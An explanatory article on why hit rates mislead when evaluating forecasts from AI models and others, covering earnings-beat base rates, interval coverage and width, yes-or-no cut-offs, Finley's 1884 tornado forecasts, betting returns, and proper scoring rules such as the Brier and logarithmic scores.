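# Why hit rates mislead when scoring interval and threshold forecasts from AI systems

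## What counts as a hit in an interval, a threshold forecast and a bet

A hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true. Analysts and gamblers have long kept such tallies, and developers now use them to judge language models that forecast company results, prices and elections. The tally needs a rule for what counts as coming true: the outcome fell inside a stated range, a yes-or-no call was right, or a bet won. The hit rate depends on that rule as well as on the forecaster, so it can rise or fall with no change in what the forecaster knows. (In weather forecasting the same words often mean something else, the share of actual events that someone forecast beforehand.)

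### A headline about earnings

In May 2026 ThinkAdvisor, a trade publication for financial advisers, ran a Bloomberg story about trading contests in which most of the AI models lost money. The story also reported a better result, from a benchmark published by Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund relies on language models. OpenAI's ChatGPT got what the story calls "the direction of earnings estimates" right in 68% of cases for the last quarter of 2025, the benchmark's highest score up to then. Ten models took part, each with access to company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of earnings calls, macroeconomic data and up to ten web searches.

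Whether a 68% hit rate is good depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event happens across the whole set of questions, and the story doesn't include it. The story also omits the number of companies and doesn't define "direction", which could mean whether earnings beat or missed the analysts' estimate, whether they rose or fell from a year earlier, or whether analysts later raised or lowered their estimates.

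Suppose it meant beating the estimate. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, a bulletin from the data company FactSet, counted the results for that same quarter once 96% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index had reported. Earnings per share were above the mean estimate at 73% of them, equal to it at 6% and below it at 21%. Predicting a beat for every company would therefore have scored 73%. ChatGPT's 68% is worse than that if Intelligent Alpha's companies resembled the index, but they may not have. In the information technology sector 93% of companies beat their estimates, while in materials only 50% did, so 68% could be poor or respectable depending on which companies were in the sample.

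The base rate is lower on the year-on-year reading. Portrait Analytics' *AI vs Humans*, an account of research from 2024, reports that GPT predicted the direction of earnings correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 53%, while a rule that always predicted growth scored 55%. GPT's hit rate is better evidence of skill than a 68% hit rate that falls five points short of its base rate, because GPT beat its own base rate by about five points.

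Companies often beat earnings estimates partly because they and the analysts keep the estimates low enough to beat. Roberts (2026), in *Why companies’ earnings always seem to ‘beat’ consensus estimates*, traces the pattern to a long-standing strategy of chief executives. Analysts also tend to lower their estimates as a quarter goes on. Over the past twenty years, the combined estimate for the S&P 500 fell by an average of 3.2% in the first two months of each quarter, according to Butters.

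Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, reported that the startup, Samaya, won 40 times out of 50 against Wall Street's earnings estimates. If a win means landing closer to the reported figure than the consensus did, simply adding one cent to every consensus estimate would also do well. That rule wins whenever a company beats the consensus by more than half a cent, which S&P 500 companies do roughly three quarters of the time. Samaya may have done something much more sophisticated, but 40 wins out of 50 are not enough to show it.

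Comparing a hit rate with the base rate is necessary but can also mislead. In *FinCall-Surprise*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models material from 2,688 earnings calls held between 2019 and 2021 and asked whether each company's later earnings would surprise upwards or downwards. Upward surprises made up 79% of the cases in 2019 and 89% in 2021. Fifteen models got more than 70% right, but Shu and colleagues call this performance an illusion because most of those models mainly answered "positive". Always answering "positive" would have scored about 85% over the three years, and the best model, a small Qwen system working from the audio, scored 84%. GPT-5 scored only 62% because it answered "negative" much more often. However, averaging the share of upward surprises a model caught with the share of downward ones gives 58% for GPT-5 and 50% for the Qwen model, which is what a constant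 answer gets. GPT-5 was therefore slightly better at telling the two kinds of company apart, despite its lower hit rate. ChatGPT, which scored 68%, could likewise have some skill that its hit rate doesn't show.

### One quarter's revenue, forecast three ways

For example, a company is due to report its quarterly revenue next week, and analysts expect $10.0 billion. A forecaster thinks $10.2 billion is the most likely figure and can express that view as an interval, a probability or a bet.

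For the interval, the forecaster gives a range from $9.6 billion to $10.8 billion, called a prediction interval, and attaches a probability of 90% to it, called the nominal level. Revenue of $9.7 billion would be a hit. Revenue of $10.9 billion or $14 billion would be a miss, although the second error is far worse. One hit or miss is very little evidence of whether 90% was the right probability. The hit rate over many intervals is called coverage, and it should be close to the nominal level rather than as high as possible. At a nominal level of 90%, 99 hits in 100 would suggest that the ranges were too wide, and 70 that they were too narrow.

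The second format is a threshold forecast, which states the probability that revenue will pass a set value, such as a 70% chance that it exceeds $10.0 billion. No single outcome makes that 70% right or wrong. To score the forecast as a hit or a miss, an evaluator picks a cut-off, usually 50%, and counts any probability above it as a yes, so 51%, 70% and 99% all count as the same answer.

*Belief-State Management* contains a real question of this kind, about whether the food company Campbell's would report earnings of more than $0.39 a share.

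The AI agent studied in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) began by assuming that companies beat estimates 60–70% of the time. It then weighed pessimistic analyst revisions against company guidance that implied about $0.42, and settled on a probability of 30–35%. A 50% cut-off turns that forecast into a "no", just as it would a forecast of 2%.

Reducing a probability to yes or no discards its calibration and sharpness. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Sharpness is how far probabilities lie from the base rate or, for intervals, how narrow they are. A forecaster who gave every S&P 500 company a 73% chance of beating its estimate would have been perfectly calibrated for the fourth quarter of 2025, but those forecasts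 would not have helped anyone choose between two companies.

The third format is a bet. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the contract on "revenue above $10.0 billion" costs 62 cents. Our forecaster, who puts the chance at 70%, expects it to pay 70 cents on average and would buy it. Someone who puts the chance at 55% would rather sell, or buy the opposite contract for about 38 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance, so traders read a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62%. This reading is approximate because fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money until settlement can all keep the price from matching what traders believe.

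The gap between the forecaster's probability and the market price is the edge, here 8 percentage points. Most bettors risk money only when the edge reaches some minimum, called their bet threshold. Some set the threshold on confidence instead. With a bet threshold of 5 points the forecaster buys, but with one of 10 points the forecaster doesn't bet, so the forecast never enters the record of wins and losses.

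If the company reports $9.9 billion, the interval is a hit, the threshold call is a miss and the bet loses 62 cents, even though all three are based on the same beliefs and scored against the same outcome.

A tally of winning bets also leaves out the price and size of each bet. A buyer who pays 62 cents for a $1 payout has to win 62% of the time to break even, and one who pays 95 cents and wins 94% of the time loses money. Elm Wealth (2026) found that many players of its online trading game took too much risk while quite a few took very little, so two players who were right equally often could finish with very different sums.

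A market price can be read as a probability, so researchers can score the market like any other forecaster. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scores 23 language models alongside the market. GPT-5 came close to the market on the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome. The models' ranking changed with the measure. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, ranked third on the Brier score, first on calibration and second on the return from betting.

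Newspapers prefer to treat a betting market as if it picked winners. *Polymarket Bettors Called Earnings Right 78.5% of the Time* (FitzGerald, 2026) compared that figure with 43.7% for Wall Street analysts. *Companies Beat Earnings 75.9% of the Time* (FitzGerald, 2026) appeared two days later. If the 78.5% and 75.9% figures cover much the same companies, the bettors did less than three points better than someone who always predicted a beat.

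### Width, cut-off and selection

The forecaster chooses the width of an interval and could replace $9.6–10.8 billion with $8–12 billion. The wider interval would almost never miss, but an investor would learn almost nothing from it.

For a threshold forecast, the evaluator sets two cut-offs, the probability that separates yes from no and the revenue figure in the question. If our forecaster's 10% chance of a miss splits evenly between the two ends of the interval, revenue has a 95% chance of passing $9.6 billion, compared with 70% for $10.0 billion. A test full of questions with low thresholds like $9.6 billion produces high hit rates. The treatment of ties matters too, since changing "above the estimate" to "at or above the estimate" raises the base rate in Butters' count from 73% to 79%.

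In earnings benchmarks, the hit rate can depend heavily on what counts as a hit. *FinCutBench* (2026) scores earnings-per-share forecasts for a group of 50 companies by amount and by direction from the year before (up, down or unchanged). Its hit rates include 52% and 37% for amount, and 87% and 78% for direction. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), 41.1% of the models' direct forecasts fell inside the range of analysts' forecasts. The strongest models came closer to the truth than the median analyst about 40–43% of the time, and closer than the best analyst 22–25% of the time. The 41.1% figure measures agreement with analysts, not accuracy. When the researchers anchored the models to the consensus, the forecasts became more like the analysts', but their errors against reported earnings grew.

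A hit rate also depends on which forecasts are counted. The forecaster may bet on some questions and skip others, or the evaluator may drop cases afterwards. Shu and colleagues excluded every surprise smaller than half a standard deviation of the analysts' forecasts, arguing that small surprises barely move markets and may reflect earnings management. That is sensible, but the resulting hit rates apply only to large surprises, and nobody knows in advance which surprises will be large. Reporting only the best of ten models, as the 68% headline figure does, is also a selection, because luck partly determines which model comes first.

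*TimeSeek* (2026) compares language models with prediction markets. Claude's probability differed from the market price by more than 20 points 303 times. Claude won 80.9% of the 68 such disagreements where the market was close to a toss-up, 65.4% of the 52 on somewhat more settled markets, and 19.8% of the 81 on easy markets, where the price was already near $0 or $1. Across these three groups, it won about 52%. All of these percentages are accurate, but a reader shown only the 80.9% would judge Claude's betting very differently from one shown only the 19.8%.

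The unit of counting can also change what counts as a hit. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) report hit rates of about 90% for GPT-4 on the market's first reaction to news headlines. They count by portfolio-day, so one hit covers a basket of stocks on one day and can include wrong calls on individual companies. They also say that investors could not have traded on this first reaction.

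### Why people keep using hit rates

A hit rate such as "40 out of 50" is easy to understand, while a Brier score of 0.184 needs an explanation and something to compare it with. Hit rates also work where nobody stated a probability. Most analysts publish a single estimate for earnings, for example, and checking whether each forecast got the direction right can put that estimate and a model's answer on the same scale. When the question is about probabilities, proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score for stating their true beliefs, need more than a single estimate.

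Hit rates are also appealing because a program can do the grading. Shu and colleagues told each model to put "positive" or "negative" in a fixed place in its answer so that thousands of replies could be marked automatically. Two models tuned for finance scored 10% and 12% overall, partly because they leaned towards "negative" and partly because they ignored the required format. The researchers marked an answer wrong if they could not read it reliably, so those scores reflect both forecasting and the ability to follow instructions.

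*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) makes a better argument for counting directions. The study asks models to predict how markets will move when official economic figures come out. A few very large moves can dominate a squared-error score, whereas a count of correct signs is steadier. The sign also determines whether a trader who bought or sold before the announcement made money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B ranked near the top on squared error but did worse than a coin flip on direction, even when larger events were given more weight. They had predicted small moves, which limits squared errors but doesn't help a trader decide whether to buy or sell.

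## How interval width and threshold determine the hit rate

### The width of an interval

Suppose two forecasters predict the same quantity many times. Their errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first forecaster and 2 for the second, and both know how large their own errors tend to be. An outcome falls within 1.645 standard deviations of the forecast 90% of the time, so the first forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.29 wide and the second's are 6.58 wide. Both sets of intervals have 90% coverage, which shows that both forecasters judge the size of their own errors correctly but doesn't show that the first forecaster's errors are typically half as large.

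An evaluator could instead fix the width and count a hit whenever the outcome lies within w of the forecast. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the hit rate is 2Φ(w/σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Distance that counts as a hit | Hit rate, σ = 1 | Hit rate, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 8% | 4% |
| ±1 | 68% | 38% |
| ±3 | 99.7% | 87% |
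| ±6 | almost 100% | 99.7% |

The better forecaster leads at every width, but by 30 percentage points at ±1 and by almost nothing at ±6.

The interval width can change which of two forecasters has the higher hit rate when their errors are distributed differently. Suppose one forecaster is 2% off on 60 questions out of 100 and 50% off on the other 40, while a second is 8% off on every question. If a hit means landing within 5% of the truth, the first forecaster's hit rate is 60% and the second's is 0%. Widening the interval to 10% leaves the first at 60% but raises the second to 100%.

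### Coverage without knowledge

Forecasters who choose their own interval widths can reach any coverage they like. A forecaster asked for ten 90% intervals can make nine of them run from minus infinity to plus infinity and make the tenth a single implausible value, such as quarterly revenue of exactly three cents. The nine hits and one miss give 90% coverage, even if the forecaster knows nothing about any of the ten questions.

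Statisticians use a randomised version of this trick as a warning. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a procedure that returns every possible value with probability 1 − α, the coverage target, and an empty set otherwise. (Conformal prediction methods set the width of a model's intervals from its errors on earlier data.) *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) calls the resulting intervals meaningless, although they meet the target.

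Requiring 90% coverage on each individual question, rather than on average, doesn't solve the problem. The randomised trick still passes, because every question has the same 90% chance of an infinite interval. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that if the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees such coverage for every case, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce intervals of infinite expected length, even on well-behaved data. Methods that give useful intervals therefore usually guarantee coverage only on average, and a 90% average can mean 100% coverage on the easy half of the questions and 80% on the hard half.

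A method can have good coverage and an ordinary median width even when many of its intervals are infinitely wide. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, compared several ways of setting 95% intervals for the share price of American Express. One existing method, DtACI, covered 95.6% of outcomes with a median width of 12.6, similar to its rivals' 11.5 to 13.8. However, at least a tenth of its intervals were infinitely wide. The method that Liu and colleagues propose covered only 93.2% of outcomes but never gave an infinite interval. Someone who checked only coverage and median width would probably have picked DtACI.

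Finite intervals can also be too wide to use. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), 98 of 100 intervals contained the between-group gap they were meant to predict. But the intervals were about 0.94 wide, which was large compared with the gaps, so they gave almost no indication of whether a gap was close to zero.

### "Within 10% of the truth"

Many tests of language models ask for a single number and mark it right if it is close enough to the answer. This puts an interval around the answer, and the hit rate depends on how wide the evaluator makes it. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) addresses this by reporting the share of predictions within each of several tolerances, such as 5, 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. It also gives partial credit that shrinks steadily to zero at the edge of the tolerance, so a prediction that is one minute off scores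 higher than one that is 29 minutes off.

A percentage tolerance gets narrower as the true value gets smaller. "Within 10%" allows a range of $2 billion around revenue of $10 billion and 8 cents around earnings of 40 cents a share, but only 0.4 cents around earnings of 2 cents a share. A test with many companies near break-even will produce low hit rates for that reason alone. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on Earth-system data, avoids tiny tolerances by using the largest of a fixed amount, a percentage of the true value and a minimum set for that type of answer. It also reports a more lenient score that gives half a point, instead of none, for an error of twice the tolerance.

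Percentage tolerances also give forecasters a reason to forecast high, because the allowance grows with the true value. Suppose a forecaster thinks revenue is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5 billion and $15 billion. A forecast of $10 billion, the forecaster's expected value, has a 20% chance of being within 10% of the truth, because revenue would have to fall between $9.09 billion and $11.11 billion. A forecast of $13.5 billion has a 27% chance, because it is a hit if revenue falls between $12.27 billion and $15 billion.

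The marking rule can change how models rank even when each question has one settled answer. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, put 406 questions on Indian financial regulation to twelve models and marked the same answers in different ways. Under strict text matching, a DeepSeek model came last with 75%. It tied for first when answers that a second AI model judged correct also counted, because that model accepted 94% of the answers that text matching had rejected. These questions weren't forecasts, but forecasting tests with free-text answers also require a choice of marking rule.

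### The cut-off between yes and no

The hit rate for yes-or-no questions depends on the cut-off, just as the hit rate for intervals depends on their width. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance to each of 100 events and a 60% chance to each of another 100. If 95 events in the first group and 60 in the second happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 50%, every forecast counts as a yes and 155 out of 200 are right, a hit rate of 77.5%.

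If the evaluator raises the cut-off to 70%, the 60% forecasts become "no". Only 40 of those are right, so the hit rate falls to 67.5%. If the evaluator keeps only the confident forecasts, the hit rate rises to 95%. The forecaster and the 200 original forecasts are the same in all three cases.

A forecaster who gave all 200 events the same 77.5% chance would also have a hit rate of 77.5% with a threshold of 50%.

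If a calibrated forecaster gives each event a probability p, their expected hit rate with a 50% cut-off is the average of p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This rate therefore depends heavily on how uncertain the questions are. For example, nobody can expect to beat 50% on fair coin tosses, while nearly anyone can reach 99% on whether the sun will rise.

Many questions in tests built from prediction markets are close to settled, which makes a high hit rate easy to reach. For *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 contract prices from Kalshi, an American prediction market, over the last ten days or so of each contract's life. About two thirds of the prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. If prices matched the true frequencies, a language model could be right roughly 88% of the time by always picking the more expensive side. This estimate takes the midpoint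 of each ten-cent band as its price.

One outcome can also settle several questions. Kalshi lists separate contracts on whether monthly inflation will exceed each of several values, and a forecaster with a rough idea of inflation will easily get the contracts on extreme values right.

### Finley's tornadoes

The best-known case of a misleading hit rate dates from 1884. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had been issuing experimental tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. From March to May he classed conditions in each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reprints Finley's monthly results, corrects one total and pools them:

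| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

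Finley's forecasts differ from the constant forecast of "no tornado" only in his 100 tornado warnings. Each of the 28 correct warnings gives him one more hit than the constant forecast, and each of the 72 false alarms gives him one fewer. A warning therefore improves the expected hit rate only if a tornado is more likely than not. By that standard, Finley should almost never have issued one, because a tornado usually didn't come even in the conditions he judged most dangerous.

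Finley's warnings were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of them, compared with a base rate of 1.8%, and he predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes. A family deciding whether to stay near its storm cellar would have learned much more from his forecasts than from the constant forecast. The hit rate gives false alarms and missed tornadoes equal weight, but most people living in those districts would have considered a missed tornado worse.

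The pooled figures also hide one stretch in which Finley beat the constant forecast. In May, eight of his ten eight-hour warnings came true, and he missed six tornadoes in 558 forecasts. He scored 98.6%, while never forecasting a tornado would have scored 97.5%. In March, only six of his 43 warnings came true, and he scored 94.3%, against 98.3% for the constant forecast. He may have improved with practice, but ten warnings aren't many to judge by.

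Finley's critics proposed other measures. Gilbert left out the 2,680 easy cases and divided the 28 successes by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 23%. Subtracting the roughly two successes that random warnings would have produced lowers this to 22%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes Finley caught, 55%, and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he gave a false alarm, 3%, to get 52%. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, corrected the original percentage for chance and got 36%, but wrote that removing chance from such mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gets the same figures from the same table. The figures differ so much because each measure weights the four cells of the table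 differently.

The critics also saw that the hit rate depends on how exact a forecast has to be. According to Murphy, a meteorologist named Curtis applied Gilbert's first measure to Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and got 21%. When Curtis included neighbouring districts in both the forecasts and the observations, the figure rose to 40%. In 1889 another meteorologist, Clayton, observed that a more specific forecast is usually more valuable but succeeds less often. He wanted forecasters to state in advance how much leeway they would allow themselves.

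### The hit rate a bettor needs

A bet adds a price to the forecast, and the price determines what counts as a good hit rate. Suppose a contract costs P dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. A buyer who wins a share w of such bets gains 1 − P on each win and loses P on each loss, so the average profit per contract is

w(1 − P) − (1 − w)P = w − P.

If a contract costs P dollars and pays $1 when it wins, the buyer breaks even when the hit rate w equals P. The return on investment (ROI), which is profit divided by the money staked, is w/P − 1. Bookmakers often quote a payoff ratio b instead of a price, where b is the profit on each dollar of a winning bet. Since b = (1 − P)/P, the break-even hit rate is 1/(1 + b), so a bet that doubles the bettor's money (b = 1) has to win half the time to break even.

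If a winning contract pays $1, a trader who buys at 95 cents loses money even with a 94% hit rate. A trader who buys 100 contracts at 10 cents and wins only 13 spends $10 and gets back $13, a return of 30%.

By the same arithmetic, one of the *TimeSeek* results may be better than it looks. Claude won only 19.8% of its large disagreements with markets that were nearly settled, but contracts on the outcome that traders in such a market think unlikely are cheap. If Claude had bought the contracts it favoured at an average of 10 cents, it would have almost doubled its money.

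Fees raise the hit rate a bettor needs to break even. During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged traders who accepted someone else's offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, rounding the total up to the next cent. Before rounding, the fee raises the break-even rate from 50% to 51.75% on a 50-cent contract and from 95% to 95.3% on a 95-cent one.

In real markets, cheap contracts have tended to win less often than their prices imply. On Kalshi, buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) calculated what buyers in 588 million Polymarket trades would have earned by holding their contracts until they settled. Per dollar spent, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents and purchases at 90 cents or more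 earned 0.8 cents. A trader who bought only contracts at 90 cents or more would have had a very high hit rate but a return of less than 1%.

The loss on cheap contracts is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how the contracts are averaged. The loss of 19.3 cents per dollar comes from pooling all the money, and its margin of error includes zero. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted every contract equally, the loss shrank to 6.3 cents. When they first grouped related contracts, such as those on each candidate in the same election, and weighted the groups equally, cheap contracts gained 4.1 cents. ROI is a better guide to profit than the hit rate, but it can also change with how contracts are grouped and weighted.

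A short record is weak evidence of whether contracts at either end of the price range win as often as their prices imply. If 10-cent contracts truly win 10% of the time, 100 of them will produce 13 or more wins fairly often by luck. The gap between 13% and 10% reaches two standard errors only after about 400 independent bets, and the gap between 94% and 95% only after about 1,900.

### Raising the bet threshold

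A bettor's hit rate also depends on which bets they decline. Suppose a forecaster looks at three groups of 100 contracts. The first group costs 90 cents and the forecaster puts the chance of winning at 93%. The second costs 60 cents, with a chance of 68%, and the third costs 20 cents, with a chance of 35%. The edges are 3, 8 and 15 points. If the forecaster's probabilities are right and each bet is a single contract, different betting rules give these records:

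| Rule for placing a bet | Bets | Wins | Hit rate | Average price | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of at least 2 points | 300 | 196 | 65% | 57 cents | 15% |
| Edge of at least 5 points | 200 | 103 | 52% | 40 cents | 29% |
| Edge of at least 10 points | 100 | 35 | 35% | 20 cents | 75% |
| Probability of at least 90% | 100 | 93 | 93% | 90 cents | 3% |

As the minimum edge rises from 2 points to 10, the hit rate falls by almost half and the ROI increases fivefold. Total profit falls from $26 to $15, because the forecaster gives up many smaller gains. Setting the threshold on confidence instead produces the highest hit rate in the table but the lowest return.

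A forecaster who knew nothing beyond the market price could show much the same pattern, because the hit rates would match the average prices of 57%, 40%, 20% and 90%. The useful comparison is between each row's hit rate and its average price, and it works only when every bet buys the same number of contracts. A bettor who stakes an equal sum each time buys many more of the cheap contracts, which would raise the ROI in the first row from 15% to 31%.

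The table makes high thresholds look better than they are because it assumes that the forecaster is right. In practice, a large gap between a forecast and the price often means that the forecaster has missed something. A higher bet threshold therefore selects the forecaster's worst mistakes along with the best opportunities.

### Judging only the extreme outcomes

A bettor at least chooses before the outcome is known, whereas after a crash or a disaster, people tend to look back and ask who predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, on the grounds that they had failed to warn the public. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists.

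*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that this way of choosing cases can make the best possible forecaster look worse than a reckless one. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part (variance 1/3) and random noise (variance 2/3). A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. An "unconditional" forecaster always predicts the average, zero. An "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

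Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster had an average error of 0.64, the unconditional forecaster 0.80 and the extremist 2.51. When Lerch and colleagues kept only outcomes above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%, the extremist had the lowest average error at 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the perfect forecaster and 2.04 for the unconditional forecaster.

Very high outcomes mostly occur when the noise happens to be high, and nobody can predict the noise, so the perfect forecaster hasn't made a mistake in these cases. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages 0.67, so the perfect forecaster's forecast averages about 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

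Hit rates can also favor the worse forecaster when only high outcomes are scored. If both forecasters put 90% intervals of the same width around their forecasts, the perfect forecaster's intervals contain 90% of all outcomes and the extremist's about 8%. Among outcomes above 1.64, however, the perfect forecaster's intervals contain about 49% and the extremist's about 65%.

Selecting large outcomes has the opposite effect on direction forecasts. The perfect forecaster gets the sign of the outcome right about 70% of the time overall, but about 92% of the time when the outcome is more than 1.64 from zero. An earnings benchmark that drops small surprises, like Shu and colleagues', can therefore make direction forecasts look better and interval forecasts look worse.

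Forecasters who expect this kind of review have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, after which people want to know whether the forecaster had predicted it. If nobody checks the forecasts on ordinary days, the forecaster can predict a rush every morning without penalty.

The problem is most serious when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster ranked first again even among extreme outcomes once the noise was small enough. Evaluators can avoid the problem by selecting cases based on the forecast instead of the outcome, such as by checking every case with a predicted value above 1.64. This reveals the extremist's bias, because most of those predictions turn out too high. When extremes matter most, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case with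 a rule that gives more weight to the probabilities assigned to extreme values. The perfect forecaster also ranked first under such rules.

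## Scoring rules for probabilities and the decisions they serve

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a cut-off can score the stated probability itself. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. For yes-or-no events, the most common ones are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, and the logarithmic score, also known as log loss. If a forecaster reports a probability r, the scores are:

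| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − r)² | r² |
| Logarithmic score | −ln r | −ln(1 − r) |

Evaluators average the score over many questions, and lower is better. The forecaster who gave a 70% chance to revenue above $10.0 billion gets a Brier score of 0.09 if revenue passes that figure and 0.49 if it doesn't. The corresponding logarithmic scores are 0.36 and 1.20. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 whatever happens.

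The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens has an infinite logarithmic score, so one such mistake makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are.

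### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose an event has a true chance p and the forecaster reports r. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than p worsens the expected score. Forecasters don't know the true chance, but the same calculation works with their own belief in place of p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. The logarithmic score is too, because its expected value, −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), also has its only minimum at r = p.

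Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. One is the unsquared gap between the reported probability r and the outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, the expected gap is 0.6 − 0.2r, which falls as r rises, so the forecaster's best report is 100%.

Accuracy, which is the hit rate of yes-or-no calls, fails in a different way. With a 50% cut-off, every report above 50% has the same expected accuracy. Here is what three reports can expect when the true chance is 60%:

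| Report | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 0.248 | 0.689 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.392 | 1.848 |

Accuracy is a proper scoring rule because the honest report does as well as any other, but it isn't strictly proper, since reports of 51% and 99% score the same.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

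The Brier score combines several qualities of a set of forecasts, and a standard formula separates them. Group the forecasts by stated probability. In each group, let f be the stated probability and o the share of events that happened, and let b be the base rate across all the questions. Then

Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b),

where each average gives a group weight in proportion to its size. The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

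This example reuses the 200 events that showed the effect of moving the cut-off. In one half, 95% of the events happen, and in the other, 60% do, so the base rate is 77.5%. One forecaster gives events in the two halves probabilities of 95% and 60%, a second gives every event 77.5%, and an overconfident third gives 99% and 80%.

| Forecasts | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
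|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 77.5% | 0 | 0.031 | 0.174 | 0.144 |
| 77.5% throughout | 77.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| 99% and 80% | 77.5% | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.174 | 0.165 |

All three forecasters have the same accuracy. The Brier score ranks the calibrated and informative forecaster first, but it also ranks the overconfident forecaster above the constant one, even though the constant forecasts are perfectly calibrated. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists "a low Brier score indicates good calibration" among common mistakes.

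Miscalibration is easier to fix than a lack of resolution. If the record shows that events forecast at 80% have happened 60% of the time, a reader can treat "80%" as 60%, which removes the reliability term. No adjustment can add resolution to the constant forecasts, because they are the same for every event.

The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. Tornadoes followed only 1.8% of Finley's forecasts, so a constant forecast of 1.8% would have scored 0.018. That is one eighth of the 0.144 in the table, although a constant forecast contains no information about which districts were in danger. *On misconceptions about the Brier score* also points out that even forecasts that match the true risks exactly can score close to the constant forecast if those risks all lie near the base rate.

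Finley's forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting "no tornado", but a probability score can reverse that result. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and 0.85% of his other forecasts. If he had stated those two probabilities, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, about 14% lower than the 0.0179 from always stating the overall tornado frequency. This calculation favors him because it takes the probabilities from the same outcomes it scores.

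### When to act on a forecast

Most people who use a probability need it to decide whether to act. The simplest version of this decision is called the cost–loss problem. A fruit grower can pay C to protect an orchard from frost, and loses L if frost comes and the orchard is unprotected. Doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the chance of frost, so the grower should protect the orchard when p is greater than C/L, the decision threshold. If C is $1,000 and L is $10,000, the threshold is 10%.

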